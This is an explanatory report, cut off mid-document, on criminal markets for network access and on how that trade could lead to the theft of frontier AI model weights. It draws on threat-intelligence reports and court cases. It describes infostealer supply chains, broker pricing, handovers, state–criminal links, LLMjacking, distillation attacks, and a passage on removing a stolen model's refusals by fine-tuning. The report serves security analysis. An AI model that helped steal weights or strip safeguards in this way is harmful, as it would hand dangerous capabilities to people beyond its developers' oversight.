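# Criminal markets for network access and the theft of frontier AI models

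## What are access brokers, and what would stealing a frontier model involve?

An initial access broker, or access broker, is a criminal who obtains access to organisations' computer networks and sells it instead of exploiting it. The best-known buyers are extortionists, but fraudsters and spies can also use it. Brokers sell access to the networks of almost every kind of company. *The Role of Initial Access Brokers in Ransomware Operations* (2026), by the threat-intelligence company ZeroFox, found that sales of access to manufacturers and retailers stayed high throughout 2025, and that professional services, technology and government were also frequent targets.

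A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train such models at great expense. They usually sell the use of a model but keep the model itself on servers they control. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model.

Access brokers are relevant to model theft because a frontier developer is also an ordinary employer. Like a bank or a hospital, it has staff with laptops and passwords, buys software, and hires contractors. A broker can sell a way into any of these.

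### How a stolen password changes hands

Much of the trade relies on secrets, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or program use a system. A common source is the infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords, keys and session cookies (small files that keep a user logged in to a website) from an infected device. According to *IOCTA 2026*, the EU police agency Europol's assessment of online crime, infostealers supply brokers, extortionists and fraudsters.

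Suppose a bookkeeper at a pump manufacturer installs a pirated game on the laptop she uses for work. The game carries an infostealer, which copies every password in her browser, including the one for the service staff use to reach the office network from home. The infostealer's operator, who was not targeting the company, sells her passwords in a batch with thousands of others. An access broker buys the batch, searches it for company logins, tries the bookkeeper's password and finds that it works. The broker now has a foothold, meaning working unauthorised access to one account, device or server inside an organisation. He looks around a little, notes the company's country and yearly revenue, and advertises the login. By ZeroFox's figures, it might fetch between $100 and $2,000.

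The buyer is an affiliate, a criminal who carries out attacks with a ransomware crew's tools in return for a share of the ransom. Ransomware crews extort victims by encrypting their systems, threatening to publish stolen data, or both. The affiliate logs in as the bookkeeper, works from her account towards more powerful ones, and copies out contracts and payroll records. This unauthorised copying is called exfiltration. Then the affiliate encrypts the servers, and the crew threatens on its website to publish the stolen records. The infostealer's operator may never learn that the pump company exists, while the affiliate may keep most of the ransom if the company pays. Qilin, one of the dominant crews of 2025, leaves its affiliates 80 to 85 per cent of each ransom, according to Europol.

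Buying access from a broker saves the affiliate time. ZeroFox estimates that the broker's preparation usually takes weeks, and that an affiliate who starts with a purchased login can deploy ransomware within hours. The login also attracts little attention, because most monitoring software treats the use of a correct password as normal employee activity.

In practice, a broker can be closer to a partner in the attacks than a simple seller. The U.S. Department of Justice's March 2026 press release, *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*, describes Aleksei Volkov, a 26-year-old broker from St Petersburg whom a court in Indiana sentenced to 81 months in prison. Volkov himself broke into companies' systems through vulnerabilities and sold the access to several groups, including the Yanluowang ransomware crew. The resulting attacks caused more than $9 million in actual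 losses, and he received a share of the money when victims paid.

Not every attack needs a broker. Europol lists phishing, unpatched software and bribed or disgruntled insiders among the other routes, and some closed crews write their own malware and carry out their own break-ins. Europol also reports that companies have become better at coping with lost or encrypted data, so crews now rely more on threatening to publish what they have copied. This has some bearing on AI companies, because a criminal can profit from threatening to publish a valuable file without knowing how to use it.

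### Why weights differ from most company files

During training, a developer's computers repeatedly adjust the model's weights until it produces good answers. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company because these numbers are the product of all the computing power, training data and improvements in method that went into the model. Anyone building an equally capable model from scratch would need all three. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the layout of calculations that uses the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which is far less than training requires. RAND judges that a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

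A model's weights are a finished product, so they are more useful on their own than most stolen company files. Drawings for a jet engine, for example, are worth little to someone without a factory. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief who copies the weights avoids nearly all of that cost.

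Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help building weapons, and monitor their own servers for misuse. A thief who has the weights can also remove these refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. The developer cannot see what the thief uses the model for, because it no longer runs on the developer's servers. Bengio and colleagues add that thieves do not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push AI companies to deploy models carefully.

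The hardest part for the victim is that the theft has no remedy. When the pump company learns that the bookkeeper's password was stolen, an administrator resets it and the broker's copy becomes worthless. Stolen weights keep working because they run on the thief's own machines, with no connection to the developer. The closest precedent is open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues explain that a website can take down such a file, but people who already have copies keep them, and the developer cannot force a correction onto those copies. The situation is somewhat better if a single secretive thief has the model, since police might seize the machine that holds it, but nobody could be certain that no second copy existed.

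A stolen model does lose value over time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models lead the best open-weight ones by less than a year, so a stolen model soon has free competitors. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post, doubts that thieves could make much money. They lack the developer's chips and economies of scale, so they could not undercut it by selling use of the stolen model. Another government might pay $100 million or more, but would have less reason to if a free model were only a couple of months behind. Banerjee sees more value in an unreleased model that could speed up a rival country's AI research.

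These are good reasons to think that weights would be awkward to resell. They have less force against extortion, where the customer is the developer itself and the thief needs only to be believed. They also leave governments with a motive, and security specialists seem to worry about governments most. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked one task as the most important in the field: a national policy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. Purpose-built, tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights came eighth. (Several of the paper's authors work for a company that sells AI security services, as they disclose.)

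### Four thefts that people confuse

The phrase "stealing an AI model" can refer to four different acts. They require different skills and leave the victim in very different positions.

**Stealing the weights** means copying the weights file out of the developer's systems, which gives the thief the whole model permanently. In 2024, RAND described frontier models as reaching terabytes in size and expected them to grow. Unauthorised copying of a file that large is easier to notice or block than the theft of a document.

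**LLMjacking** means using stolen logins or keys to run AI models on a victim's account. The name comes from "large language model", the type of AI behind most chatbots. *LLMjacking Is a New Cyber Threat*, by the security company Truesec, explains that the victim is billed while criminals use the account or resell access to it, because AI companies charge by usage. According to the cloud-security company Sysdig, this had become a commercial business with its own marketplace by early 2026. Like access brokers, LLMjackers deal in stolen logins, but they don't obtain the model's weights. Once the victim cancels the key, they keep only the answers they have already received.

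**Distillation** means training a weaker "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" by learning from its outputs. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the practice is contentious when a competitor does it without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax. The attribution is Anthropic's own, and the company used it to argue for export controls on AI chips, which it already supported.

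Distillation does not require breaking into a network. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) notes that rivals once had to hack a company to obtain its trade secrets, but can now try to clone some of a model's abilities through the same paid interface that customers use. Google counted more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign that tried to make its Gemini model reveal its full reasoning. Distillation imitates only selected skills, and the rival still needs a model of its own to train on the answers. If the developer closes the accounts, the rival keeps the answers it has already collected.

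**Stealing code, data or research notes** is closest to ordinary corporate theft. Some of these files are harder to guard than others. RAND points out that an engineer could memorize a model's architecture, and that many more people need to know it than need to read the weights. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the developer may never have had exclusive control of it. Research notes matter most to a competitor. Weights let a thief run the current model but, as Banerjee notes, reveal little about how the developer made it, while notes and training code could help a rival build the next one. An extortionist can use any file that the company would hate to see published.

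### Who can reach what

A frontier model passes through many hands besides the developer's. A supplier, in the broad sense that matters for security, is any outside firm whose staff, software or servers touch the developer's systems or data. Developers seldom publish what their suppliers can reach, and arrangements differ from company to company, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

| Party | What it does | What it can typically reach |
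|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and sells its use | Weights, code, training data and research notes, though most staff need only some of these |
| Cloud provider | Owns the servers on which many developers train and run models | The machines that hold the weights; encryption and contracts limit what its own staff can read |
| Data-labelling contractor | Hires people to write and grade examples for training | Instructions, sample data and model answers, sometimes from a model that is not yet public |
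| Evaluation supplier | Tests the model for dangerous or faulty behaviour | Use of the model, sometimes before release or with fewer safeguards; seldom the weights |
| Software supplier | Provides email, password storage, code libraries or monitoring tools | Whatever its product touches, which can include messages, secrets and the developer's own servers |

People can use a model without being able to read its weights. Contractors and testers can do their work by sending the model requests and receiving answers, and RAND observes that most uses inside a company need no more than that. A developer can therefore put the weights behind an interface that returns answers but does not release the weights file. Protecting the weights from a cloud provider is harder, because they have to be on its machines for the model to run. This has led to interest in confidential computing, which uses special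 hardware to shield data while a chip is working on it. The specialists Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth in importance.

Access through a supplier can be valuable even without a model's weights. In April 2026, a small group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model noted for its ability to find software flaws. Fortune (2026), relaying a report by Bloomberg, said that one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps AI companies train their models. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* cites an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the breach stayed within a supplier's environment and affected none of Anthropic's own systems. Leaked information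 from one supplier and working access from another were enough to use the model, but taking the weights would presumably have required getting into Anthropic's servers or its cloud provider's.

ZeroFox expects access brokers to target suppliers more often in 2026, because breaking into one company that serves many others can give them access to dozens or even hundreds of customers' networks.

In the invented case, the bookkeeper's password was enough because the files the affiliate wanted were easy to reach from her account. A frontier model's weights are much bulkier, fewer accounts can read them, and the typical buyer of access lacks the AI chips to run them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. But a broker may sell a login for less than the price of a laptop, every supplier adds more logins to steal, and a government with money and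 patience can start from the same foothold as an extortionist. Does cheap access also make the theft of weights more likely?

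## How is access to a company's network obtained, priced and passed on?

To sell access, a broker gets into a network, checks that the access works, describes it in a listing and finds a buyer. The process can take less than two days. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement Letter* (2026) describes how Catalin Dragomir, working from outside the United States, sold a login for Oregon's emergency management office in June 2021. On about 15 June, someone broke into one of the office's computers to obtain logins, and Dragomir offered the access for sale on the dark web, a part of the internet reachable only with special software. He negotiated with a buyer, took screenshots from the office's computer as proof, and had received $3,000 in Bitcoin by the end of 16 June.

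Dragomir also admitted selling logins to the networks of at least ten other American victims, who lost $250,000 or more. He agreed to give up the $3,000 and about $6,400 in other cryptocurrency. Nothing in the plea agreement suggests that he was rich, though investigators may have found only part of his earnings.

### How brokers get in

Some brokers buy secrets that other criminals have stolen. The leading shop for these is Russian Market, which opened in 2020. The security company Rapid7 counted more than 180,000 packages of infostealer data for sale there in the first half of 2025 (*Inside Russian Market*, 2025). Each package holds the data from one infected device, and most cost about $10. Over the years, prices have ranged from $1 to $100, depending partly on the victim's country and whether the logins still worked. At $10 each, all the packages listed in those six months would have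 cost about $1.8 million.

Russian Market lets buyers search for logins to a particular web domain or for one person's email address. Infostealers mostly infect people indiscriminately, but the search lets buyers look for employees of a company they have chosen. The company could in principle run the same search on itself, but Rapid7 notes that the site restricts membership and blocks automated copying, which makes it hard for defenders to monitor.

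Other brokers break in themselves through flaws in software that is exposed to the internet. The Record's *Jordanian initial access broker pleads guilty to helping target 50 companies* describes Feras Albashiti, who traded under the name "r1z" and got into 50 companies through flaws in firewalls, the devices that control traffic in and out of a network. A broker who works this way can break into any company that uses the faulty product and hasn't fixed it, so he finds out what he has access to afterwards instead of choosing desirable victims first.

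Stolen or badly protected logins seem to be a more common way in than software flaws. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* attributes 43.9 per cent of the incidents the company handled in 2025 to valid accounts with missing or lax multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone). Software flaws account for 24.6 per cent. The company also observes that the kinds of access it sees in these incidents match the kinds that brokers advertise, and concludes that much of what intruders obtain probably ends up for sale. That may be right, but the match is weak evidence for it, because intruders who never sell access would exploit the same weaknesses.

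Next, the broker checks what the login can do. Most companies manage their computers and accounts centrally, as one "domain". An ordinary employee has a domain user account and can use the files and programs the job requires. A local administrator controls a single computer. A domain administrator can control almost every computer and account in the company, so an extortionist who buys a domain administrator's login can skip much of the work of taking over the network. Brokers therefore have a reason to stay in the network and look for a more powerful account before they sell. They are also experimenting with AI tools that find targets and sort stolen access, according to ZeroFox.

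### What goes into a listing

Dragomir's short advertisement offered administrator access through RDP (Remote Desktop Protocol, which lets someone control a Windows computer from elsewhere) to a "network with 3 servers and 50 PC in network" at an office of emergency management. The part that prosecutors quote doesn't describe the information the office held.

The broker in the invented case of the pump manufacturer might similarly describe the company as a German manufacturer with yearly revenue of $60 million and about 200 computers, and name the brand of security software they run. He would ask for perhaps $800 for a working remote login and a domain user account. A buyer can use these details to estimate how large a ransom the company might pay and how much work the attack will take.

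The broker leaves out the pump company's name because an administrator who saw it could reset the password, leaving the broker with nothing to sell. Another criminal might look for the same weakness and get in without paying. Security companies also read the forums, and some warn the victims they recognise. The broker therefore gives the name privately, once a buyer looks serious.

ZeroFox, which sells forum monitoring, reports, however, that sellers often include company names, email domains or network addresses, and it recommends that companies watch the forums for their own details. The advice is reasonable, but a company that searches only for its own name will miss anonymous listings and listings for suppliers that can reach its systems.

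Buyers usually want to see evidence before they pay. Dragomir's screenshots showed an employee's name, date of birth, social security number and email address. They were meant to prove that the login worked and that it led to sensitive personal information.

### How criminals come to trust each other

Someone who buys a login may find that it doesn't work, that the company has already noticed the intrusion, or that the seller has sold the same login to several other people. The seller may hand over the password and never be paid, and neither can take the other to court.

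Criminals deal with this partly through reputation. A seller uses the same false name for years, and the name becomes valuable because he would have to start again without it. Russian Market formally scores its sellers on how much they offer and on buyers' feedback, and gives "Diamond" status to those with more than 10,000 points. Rapid7 found that a seller who was once among the three largest on the site had no listings left in 2025, probably because the administrators had removed him. Albashiti was also well regarded under his false name, r1z. According to The Record, the firewall maker Fortinet listed r1z among 24 credible threat actors in 2022, and the security firm Kela said he had a good reputation on XSS, a Russian-language forum.

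When reputation is not enough, buyers and sellers can use escrow. The buyer pays a third person whom both sides trust, often one of the forum's administrators, and then tests the login. If it works, the administrator passes the money to the seller and usually keeps a fee. If the buyer and seller disagree, the administrator decides who gets the money and can ban a cheat. Escrow lets strangers trade, but it also gives administrators a good deal of power, and it stops working when police seize the forum.

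Reputation and escrow show whether someone keeps to a deal, but reveal very little about who that person is. Albashiti sold access to the 50 companies to an undercover FBI agent for $5,000, or $100 each. The agent later paid him $15,000 for malware that disables security software, and the FBI traced his internet address while he was demonstrating it. The same address was involved in a ransomware attack that cost an American manufacturer about $50 million. He had also used the email address behind his forum account to apply for a US visa. Dragomir's buyer, similarly, was what prosecutors call a "source of information". Sellers who fail to recognise an FBI agent presumably wouldn't recognise a foreign intelligence officer either.

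These cases are a biased sample, because brokers who sell to strangers and reuse their email addresses are the most likely to end up in court. More careful brokers may earn more and deal differently.

### What determines the price

ZeroFox considers the victim's yearly revenue the most important factor, because the buyer is usually an extortionist and a richer company can pay a larger ransom. Companies in North America, Western Europe and Australia fetch more, as do those in government, healthcare, finance and critical infrastructure. Buyers also pay extra for more powerful accounts and for access that the victim is unlikely to discover soon. ZeroFox gives these prices:

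| Type of access | What the buyer can do with it | Usual price |
|---|---|---|
| Remote login with few privileges | Connect to the office network as an employee | $100 to $2,000 |
| Domain user account | Use the files and programs of an ordinary employee | $500 to $5,000 |
| Local administrator account | Control one computer | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| Domain administrator account | Control most of the company's computers and accounts | About $8,200 on average |
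| Access to a large enterprise or critical sector | Varies | $50,000 to $100,000 or more |

A company's technical secrets are not among these factors. If a broker got into a small firm that grades answers for a frontier developer, he would probably price the login like access to any other small firm, whatever its staff could reach. A buyer who understood what the firm did could then get the login for less than it was worth.

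Brokers pay some attention to which other networks a victim connects to. In the second half of 2025, information technology was the third most common sector in the listings that Rapid7 studied, and the company thinks this is because such firms offer a way into their clients' networks. A broker would surely ask for more than the usual rate if he recognised a famous AI developer in his batch of passwords, but he is less likely to notice the name of one of its suppliers.

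A victim's revenue is a crude guide to the price of access. Brokers look up the figures online, and Rapid7 warns that these may be inaccurate. On Exploit, another Russian-language forum, victims' average revenue fell from about $314 million in late 2024 to $58 million a year later, yet the average asking price rose sixfold.

### Why the average price is misleading

Rapid7 has carried out two studies of brokers' asking prices. One, *Compromise for Sale* (2025), analysed six months of activity on the forums Exploit, XSS and BreachForums. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* gives the period as July to December 2024 and the average asking price as just over $2,700. About 39 per cent of the offers fell between $500 and $1,000, so the average was well above what many sellers asked.

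More than 70 per cent of the listings combined a way in with some user privileges. Rapid7 takes this to mean that brokers linger in their victims' networks in search of better accounts, which gives the victims time to catch them. This is encouraging for defenders but not quite proven. An employee's stolen password comes with the employee's privileges, so a broker can offer a domain user account without having lingered at all. Only 5.5 per cent of the offers included a domain administrator account. (Infosecurity Magazine describes the same result, which it puts at 71.4 per cent, as the share of brokers who offered a variety of options with each sale.)

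The second study, Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026), seems to show a steep rise in asking prices. It puts the average for the second half of 2025 at $113,275, more than 40 times the earlier figure. Rapid7 concludes that brokers have become more resourceful and "much greedier".

A few extreme listings can produce an average like this. If nine brokers ask $2,000 each and a tenth asks $1,000,000, the mean price is $101,800, which is far from any of the asking prices. The median, the middle price when the listings are sorted, is $2,000. Rapid7 published means but no medians.

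The sample also changed between the two studies. Rapid7 added two forums, DarkForums and RAMP, and these supplied 81 per cent of the new listings. Rapid7 acknowledges that DarkForums had by far the highest prices and strongly affected the average. A rough calculation shows how strongly. The five forums carried 530 listings, so an average of $113,275 implies a total of about $60 million. RAMP's 208 listings, at almost $6,400 each, make up only $1.3 million of that. Unless the three older forums were extremely expensive, the 221 listings on DarkForums must have averaged something like $250,000. (This assumes that every listing had a price and counted equally.)

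Such prices are hard to take at face value because the studies record what sellers ask, and nobody knows how many of these sellers found a buyer. Anyone who joins a forum can ask any price, and Rapid7 itself describes DarkForums as relatively open to new members and as a place for low- to mid-tier access. The payments in court records are all much smaller, at $3,000 for the Oregon login and $100 per company for the access Albashiti sold.

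RAMP's average of $6,400 is more believable, but two sellers posted almost 79 per cent of the forum's listings, so the average mostly reflects their prices.

A fairer comparison uses only the forums that appear in both studies, and it shows no clear trend. Prices on Exploit rose sixfold, while those on BreachForums fell by half. Listings on XSS fell from almost 200 in 2024 to about 20, which Rapid7 considers too few to analyse.

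Contrary to Rapid7's headline, ZeroFox found that median prices fell over three years for every type of access. The average for the cheaper types dropped from about $1,427 in early 2023 to less than $500 in early 2026. Rapid7 also reports that brokers are going after larger organisations, whereas ZeroFox found that the share of listings for companies with at least $100 million in revenue fell from 38.1 per cent in 2023 to 30.6 per cent in 2025. I trust ZeroFox more on both points because it followed the market for longer and because a median or a share is much harder for a few sellers to distort.

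### Are sales declining or moving out of sight?

ZeroFox counted 620 public listings for network access in the first quarter of 2025 and about 370 in the first quarter of 2026, a drop of 40 per cent. It argues that brokers are selling as much as before but doing more of it in private, partly because police have closed several large forums. It sees the market splitting between cheap logins, which still sell in bulk, and the best access, which brokers offer to buyers they already know.

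As evidence, ZeroFox reports that the share of listings mentioning an encrypted or private messaging tool rose from 2.2 per cent in 2023 to 11.6 per cent in 2025. This shows that more brokers want to negotiate in private, but these listings are still public and are a small minority. The central claim is difficult to check because nobody outside the trade can count the sales that never appear on a forum.

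The drop could also mean that the trade is shrinking. ZeroFox found that prices and sales fell together, which usually means that demand has fallen. It also reports that some ransomware crews have started doing their own break-ins, which would reduce demand. ZeroFox could reply that public prices would fall even if demand held steady, provided the best logins were no longer sold publicly, and the forum data fit either explanation.

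Evidence from actual break-ins doesn't depend on what brokers advertise. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates intrusions, classes the way in as "prior compromise" when one group had already broken in and another took over from it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that this was the way in for 30 per cent of the ransomware attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 15 per cent in 2024. It accounted for 10 per cent of intrusions of all kinds.

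So criminals were passing access to each other more often in the year that public listings fell. Mandiant sees only the companies that hire it, and one year's doubling could be partly chance, but its figures are evidence against the trade dying out. They don't fully support ZeroFox's account either, because much of what Mandiant describes is closer to a standing partnership than a private sale.

### How access reaches the attacker

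In these partnerships, the median time between the first break-in and the hand-over to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

The hand-over takes only 22 seconds because the two groups have arranged it in advance. That is too little time to write a listing, agree a price and collect payment. One group tricks people into installing malware, for example with a fake browser update, and the malware immediately installs the second group's tools. The second group already has its own way in by the time anyone at the company sees an alert.

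The second group may not use the access immediately. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a case in which about 70 minutes passed between a fake update and the second group's first activity in the network. That group later destroyed the victim's backups. The article reports that Mandiant saw a hand-over in only 9 per cent of its 2025 investigations, up from 4 per cent in 2022, so the 22-second figure applies to a small share of intrusions.

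Sales through forums are much slower. ZeroFox says a listing often appears days or weeks before anyone buys the access. A company may therefore have weeks to detect the intrusion if a broker is still looking for a buyer, but almost no time if the intruder already has a partner. In both cases, the first sign may be a minor alert about one laptop, and Mandiant advises companies to treat such alerts as urgent.

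What happens next depends on what the buyer wants. Extortionists eventually announce themselves, since they can't collect a ransom otherwise. In 44 per cent of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Before announcing themselves, many extortionists now look for the company's backups and the systems that manage its accounts, so that the victim can't recover without paying.

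Spies have no reason to reveal themselves, and Mandiant found that espionage intrusions in 2025 lasted a median of 122 days before discovery, compared with 14 days for intrusions in general. If someone bought a login to an AI company to copy its research, the company might not find out for months, and by then the broker's listing would probably be gone.

### What brokers earn

The court records about Aleksei Volkov, the broker who worked with the Yanluowang ransomware crew, show why a broker might prefer to partner with attackers rather than just sell them access. *Russian initial access broker pleads guilty to hacking charges in US court* (Hollingworth, 2025) reports that Volkov received $1,000 in Bitcoin at the start and generally 15 to 20 per cent of the profits from a ransom. Cyberwarzone's *Russian Initial Access Broker Pleads Guilty in US for Yanluowang Ransomware Attacks* describes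 the arrangement slightly differently, as a flat fee of $1,000 per network at first and a percentage later.

Investigators traced two of Volkov's shares. A company in Philadelphia paid $500,000, of which he received about $94,000. An organisation in Michigan paid $1 million, of which he received about $162,000.

A percentage of the ransom is riskier for the seller than a flat fee, because many victims refuse to pay. CyberScoop's *Russian national pleads guilty to breaking into networks for Yanluowang ransomware attacks* reports that prosecutors tied Volkov to attacks on seven American businesses, only two of which paid. His two shares still average about $36,600 across the seven businesses, compared with the $1,000 each he would have earned from flat fees.

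A broker who takes a percentage has to trust the crew, because he doesn't sit in on the negotiations and they could lie about the ransom or keep his share. A flat fee in escrow avoids this problem, which may be why it suits strangers. Groups that have worked together for a while can share the proceeds, and Rapid7 noticed that listings on RAMP, which is invitation-only, emphasised revenue-sharing.

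The affiliate and the crew that supplies the ransomware also take shares. In a case against three men who worked in the cybersecurity industry, the U.S. Department of Justice says they gave the ALPHV BlackCat crew 20 per cent of their ransoms and kept the rest. The department also says the Nefilim crew charged one of its affiliates 20 per cent. If these terms had applied to the Michigan ransom of $1 million, the crew would have received $200,000 and Volkov $162,000, leaving about $638,000 for whoever carried out the attack. This is only an illustration, because the crews' terms come from other cases, but it suggests that a broker with a good arrangement can earn almost as much as the crew.

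The U.S. Department of Justice's *Petition to Enter Plea of Guilty and Plea Agreement* (2025) includes a money judgment of $1,552,023 against Volkov for the proceeds of his offences. Hollingworth puts the total of the two ransoms at $1.55 million, so the judgment appears to cover everything the victims paid, including the money that went to other people.

The same agreement lists each victim's loss. One company accounts for $7.2 million of the $9.2 million total, and the smallest loss is about $26,000. Volkov could hardly have predicted these figures when he sold the access. The price of a login reflects what the broker and the buyer expect to make from it, and the damage to the victim can be hundreds or thousands of times that price.

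The charge for the sale itself, trafficking in access information, carried a maximum of one year in prison, compared with ten years for access device fraud and twenty for conspiracy to launder money. Volkov's 81-month sentence covered all six charges, several of which concerned his part in the extortion or what he did with the money.

Profit-sharing also limits who can compete for the best access. An extortionist can offer a broker part of a ransom, but someone who wants to copy files quietly has no ransom to share and would have to pay a fixed price. To outbid the Yanluowang crew for access to a promising victim, such a buyer might have to offer tens of thousands of dollars instead of $1,000. A government could pay that far more easily than a petty criminal could.

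## Do governments buy, sell or share access with criminals?

A government could easily outbid an extortionist for a promising login, but it is hard to tell whether any has, because neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to publicise the sale. Most of the evidence comes from investigators who find two groups' tools in the same network and try to work out how the second group got in.

In documented cases, spies have used access obtained by criminals, hackers with government ties have supplied access to extortionists, and state-linked groups have let each other into networks. China's security services also pay private contractors for stolen data. None of the cases clearly shows a government agency paying an ordinary criminal broker for a login.

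Reports linking governments to criminals can be mistaken, because investigators usually identify a group by its malware, servers and choice of victims, which different groups can share. The reports may also be one-sided, because most come from American companies and agencies, which write mainly about Russia, China, Iran and North Korea and have little reason to expose their own government.

### Spies who use criminals' access

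The best-documented example is Secret Blizzard, also known as Turla. The U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attributes the group to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. Microsoft found that in March and April 2024, Secret Blizzard used the criminal malware Amadey to put its own spying tools on devices associated with the Ukrainian military.

Criminals use Amadey to infect computers around the world, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. Very few of those computers would interest a spy, so Secret Blizzard ran a small survey program on the ones that looked promising, such as those connected through Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian front-line troops commonly use. The program collected details of each computer's files, network connections and security settings. If the results were interesting, the group installed a backdoor, which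 is malware that lets an intruder come back.

Microsoft saw the spying tools on the devices but couldn't establish how Secret Blizzard got access to Amadey. The group may have paid for it, since Amadey is available as a service, or it may have secretly accessed the criminals' control panel. Secret Blizzard's program contacted the group's own server, which Microsoft says could mean that the group did not directly control Amadey's server.

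Secret Blizzard has also used access from groups that are not ordinary criminals. In January 2024, Storm-1837, a Russia-based group that targets Ukrainian drone pilots, had a backdoor running on a Ukrainian military device, and Secret Blizzard's tools appeared there at about the same time. Microsoft inferred from the timing that the backdoor had delivered the tools, but didn't see it happen. According to Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024), Secret Blizzard also worked through servers belonging to Storm-0156, another government's hackers, who used some of the servers to gather files stolen in Afghanistan and India.

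The Record reports that researchers know of at least four cases in which Secret Blizzard embedded itself in someone else's operation. Microsoft considers this a deliberate but unusual method. The group more often starts with spear phishing (sending deceptive messages to chosen people).

### State hackers who supply extortionists

Some state-linked hackers also supply criminals with access. CISA's *Iran-based Cyber Actors Enabling Ransomware Attacks on US Organizations* (2024), a joint advisory with the FBI and the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center, describes an Iranian group that security companies call Pioneer Kitten. Using names such as "Br0k3r" and "xplfinder", its members offered domain administrator logins to networks around the world. They first advertised on criminal marketplaces, then worked directly with affiliates of the ransomware groups NoEscape, RansomHouse and ALPHV BlackCat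 for a percentage of the ransoms. They also helped to lock victims' networks and plan the extortion.

The affiliates may not have known whom they were dealing with, because the Iranians were deliberately vague about their nationality.

The FBI believes that the same people also spy for Iran's government, including by stealing sensitive technical data from organisations in Israel and Azerbaijan. It considers the ransomware work separate and probably unauthorised, because the hackers had expressed concern about the government monitoring their cryptocurrency. If that is right, the hackers were earning money for themselves rather than selling access on Iran's behalf.

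Such moonlighting is still a problem for the companies that are hacked. The FBI judges that Pioneer Kitten chose its targets mainly by looking for devices with known flaws, so it could easily break into a company that didn't interest Iran. If that company turned out to hold valuable research, the group would already have access and a second possible customer.

In October 2024, the FBI and other agencies warned of Iranian hackers who guessed passwords or bombarded employees with login requests until someone approved one. The hackers' victims included information technology companies. The agencies thought the hackers probably wanted logins and descriptions of networks to sell to criminals.

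The evidence about North Korea is thinner. Unit 42, the investigations team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, responded to a ransomware attack on a client in September 2024. It found that a group it calls Jumpy Pisces, which it links to North Korean military intelligence, had entered the client's network in May through a stolen account. The group's tools kept contacting its server, with some quiet periods, until early September. An unidentified intruder then logged in with the same account and removed the security software before Play ransomware was deployed.

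Unit 42 is highly confident that Jumpy Pisces made the first break-in, but only moderately confident that it collaborated with Play's operators. The shared account doesn't prove collaboration, because both groups could have bought the same password from a seller who sold copies of the same infostealer data to each. But the timing makes a coincidence less likely. Jumpy Pisces' tools were active until the day before the ransomware appeared, and its server has been offline since the day of the attack.

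Unit 42 couldn't tell whether the North Koreans had sold the access or become affiliates of Play. Play's operators deny renting their ransomware to affiliates. If they are telling the truth, a sale is the better explanation.

### State-linked groups that let each other in

The security company Trend Micro reports in *The Rise of Collaborative Tactics Among China-aligned Cyber Espionage Campaigns* that Earth Estries, a group it regards as aligned with China, has let another such group, Earth Naga, into at least two victims' networks. One belonged to a major mobile retail company in the Asia-Pacific region and the other to a government agency in South-East Asia.

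At the government agency, Earth Estries probably took over an internal web server in January 2025, and by March its tools were on several other machines. Another backdoor, ShadowPad, then arrived through a connection that one of Earth Estries' backdoors had opened. Several Chinese groups use ShadowPad, so the malware alone does not identify its user. But this copy connected to a server that Trend Micro links to Earth Naga, and the company saw no sign that either group had hijacked the other's tools.

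Trend Micro calls the arrangement "Premier Pass" and distinguishes it from ordinary brokering, in which the broker usually sells a way into a network. Earth Naga instead received access to the valuable systems themselves. The company suspects that this has become a service for a small circle of Chinese groups, but two cases are weak evidence, and neither shows that Earth Naga paid.

Two groups in the same network are not necessarily cooperating. If both entered through the same badly protected server, Trend Micro assumes the overlap is probably accidental. When groups cooperate closely, one may prepare a machine for the other to work from and connect it through an ordinary cloud service. Investigators then have very little chance of telling who is using the machine.

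Russian groups may cooperate in the same way. Trend Micro cites a September 2025 report by the security company ESET, in which malware from the group Gamaredon appeared to install malware from Turla, which Microsoft calls Secret Blizzard. Trend Micro could not confirm this.

Some "state" groups may also be partly private. Trend Micro treats Flax Typhoon as another name for Earth Naga. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker* mentions earlier sanctions against a Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, for its role in Flax Typhoon. An apparent case of one government team helping another could therefore involve at least one business.

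### Private suppliers

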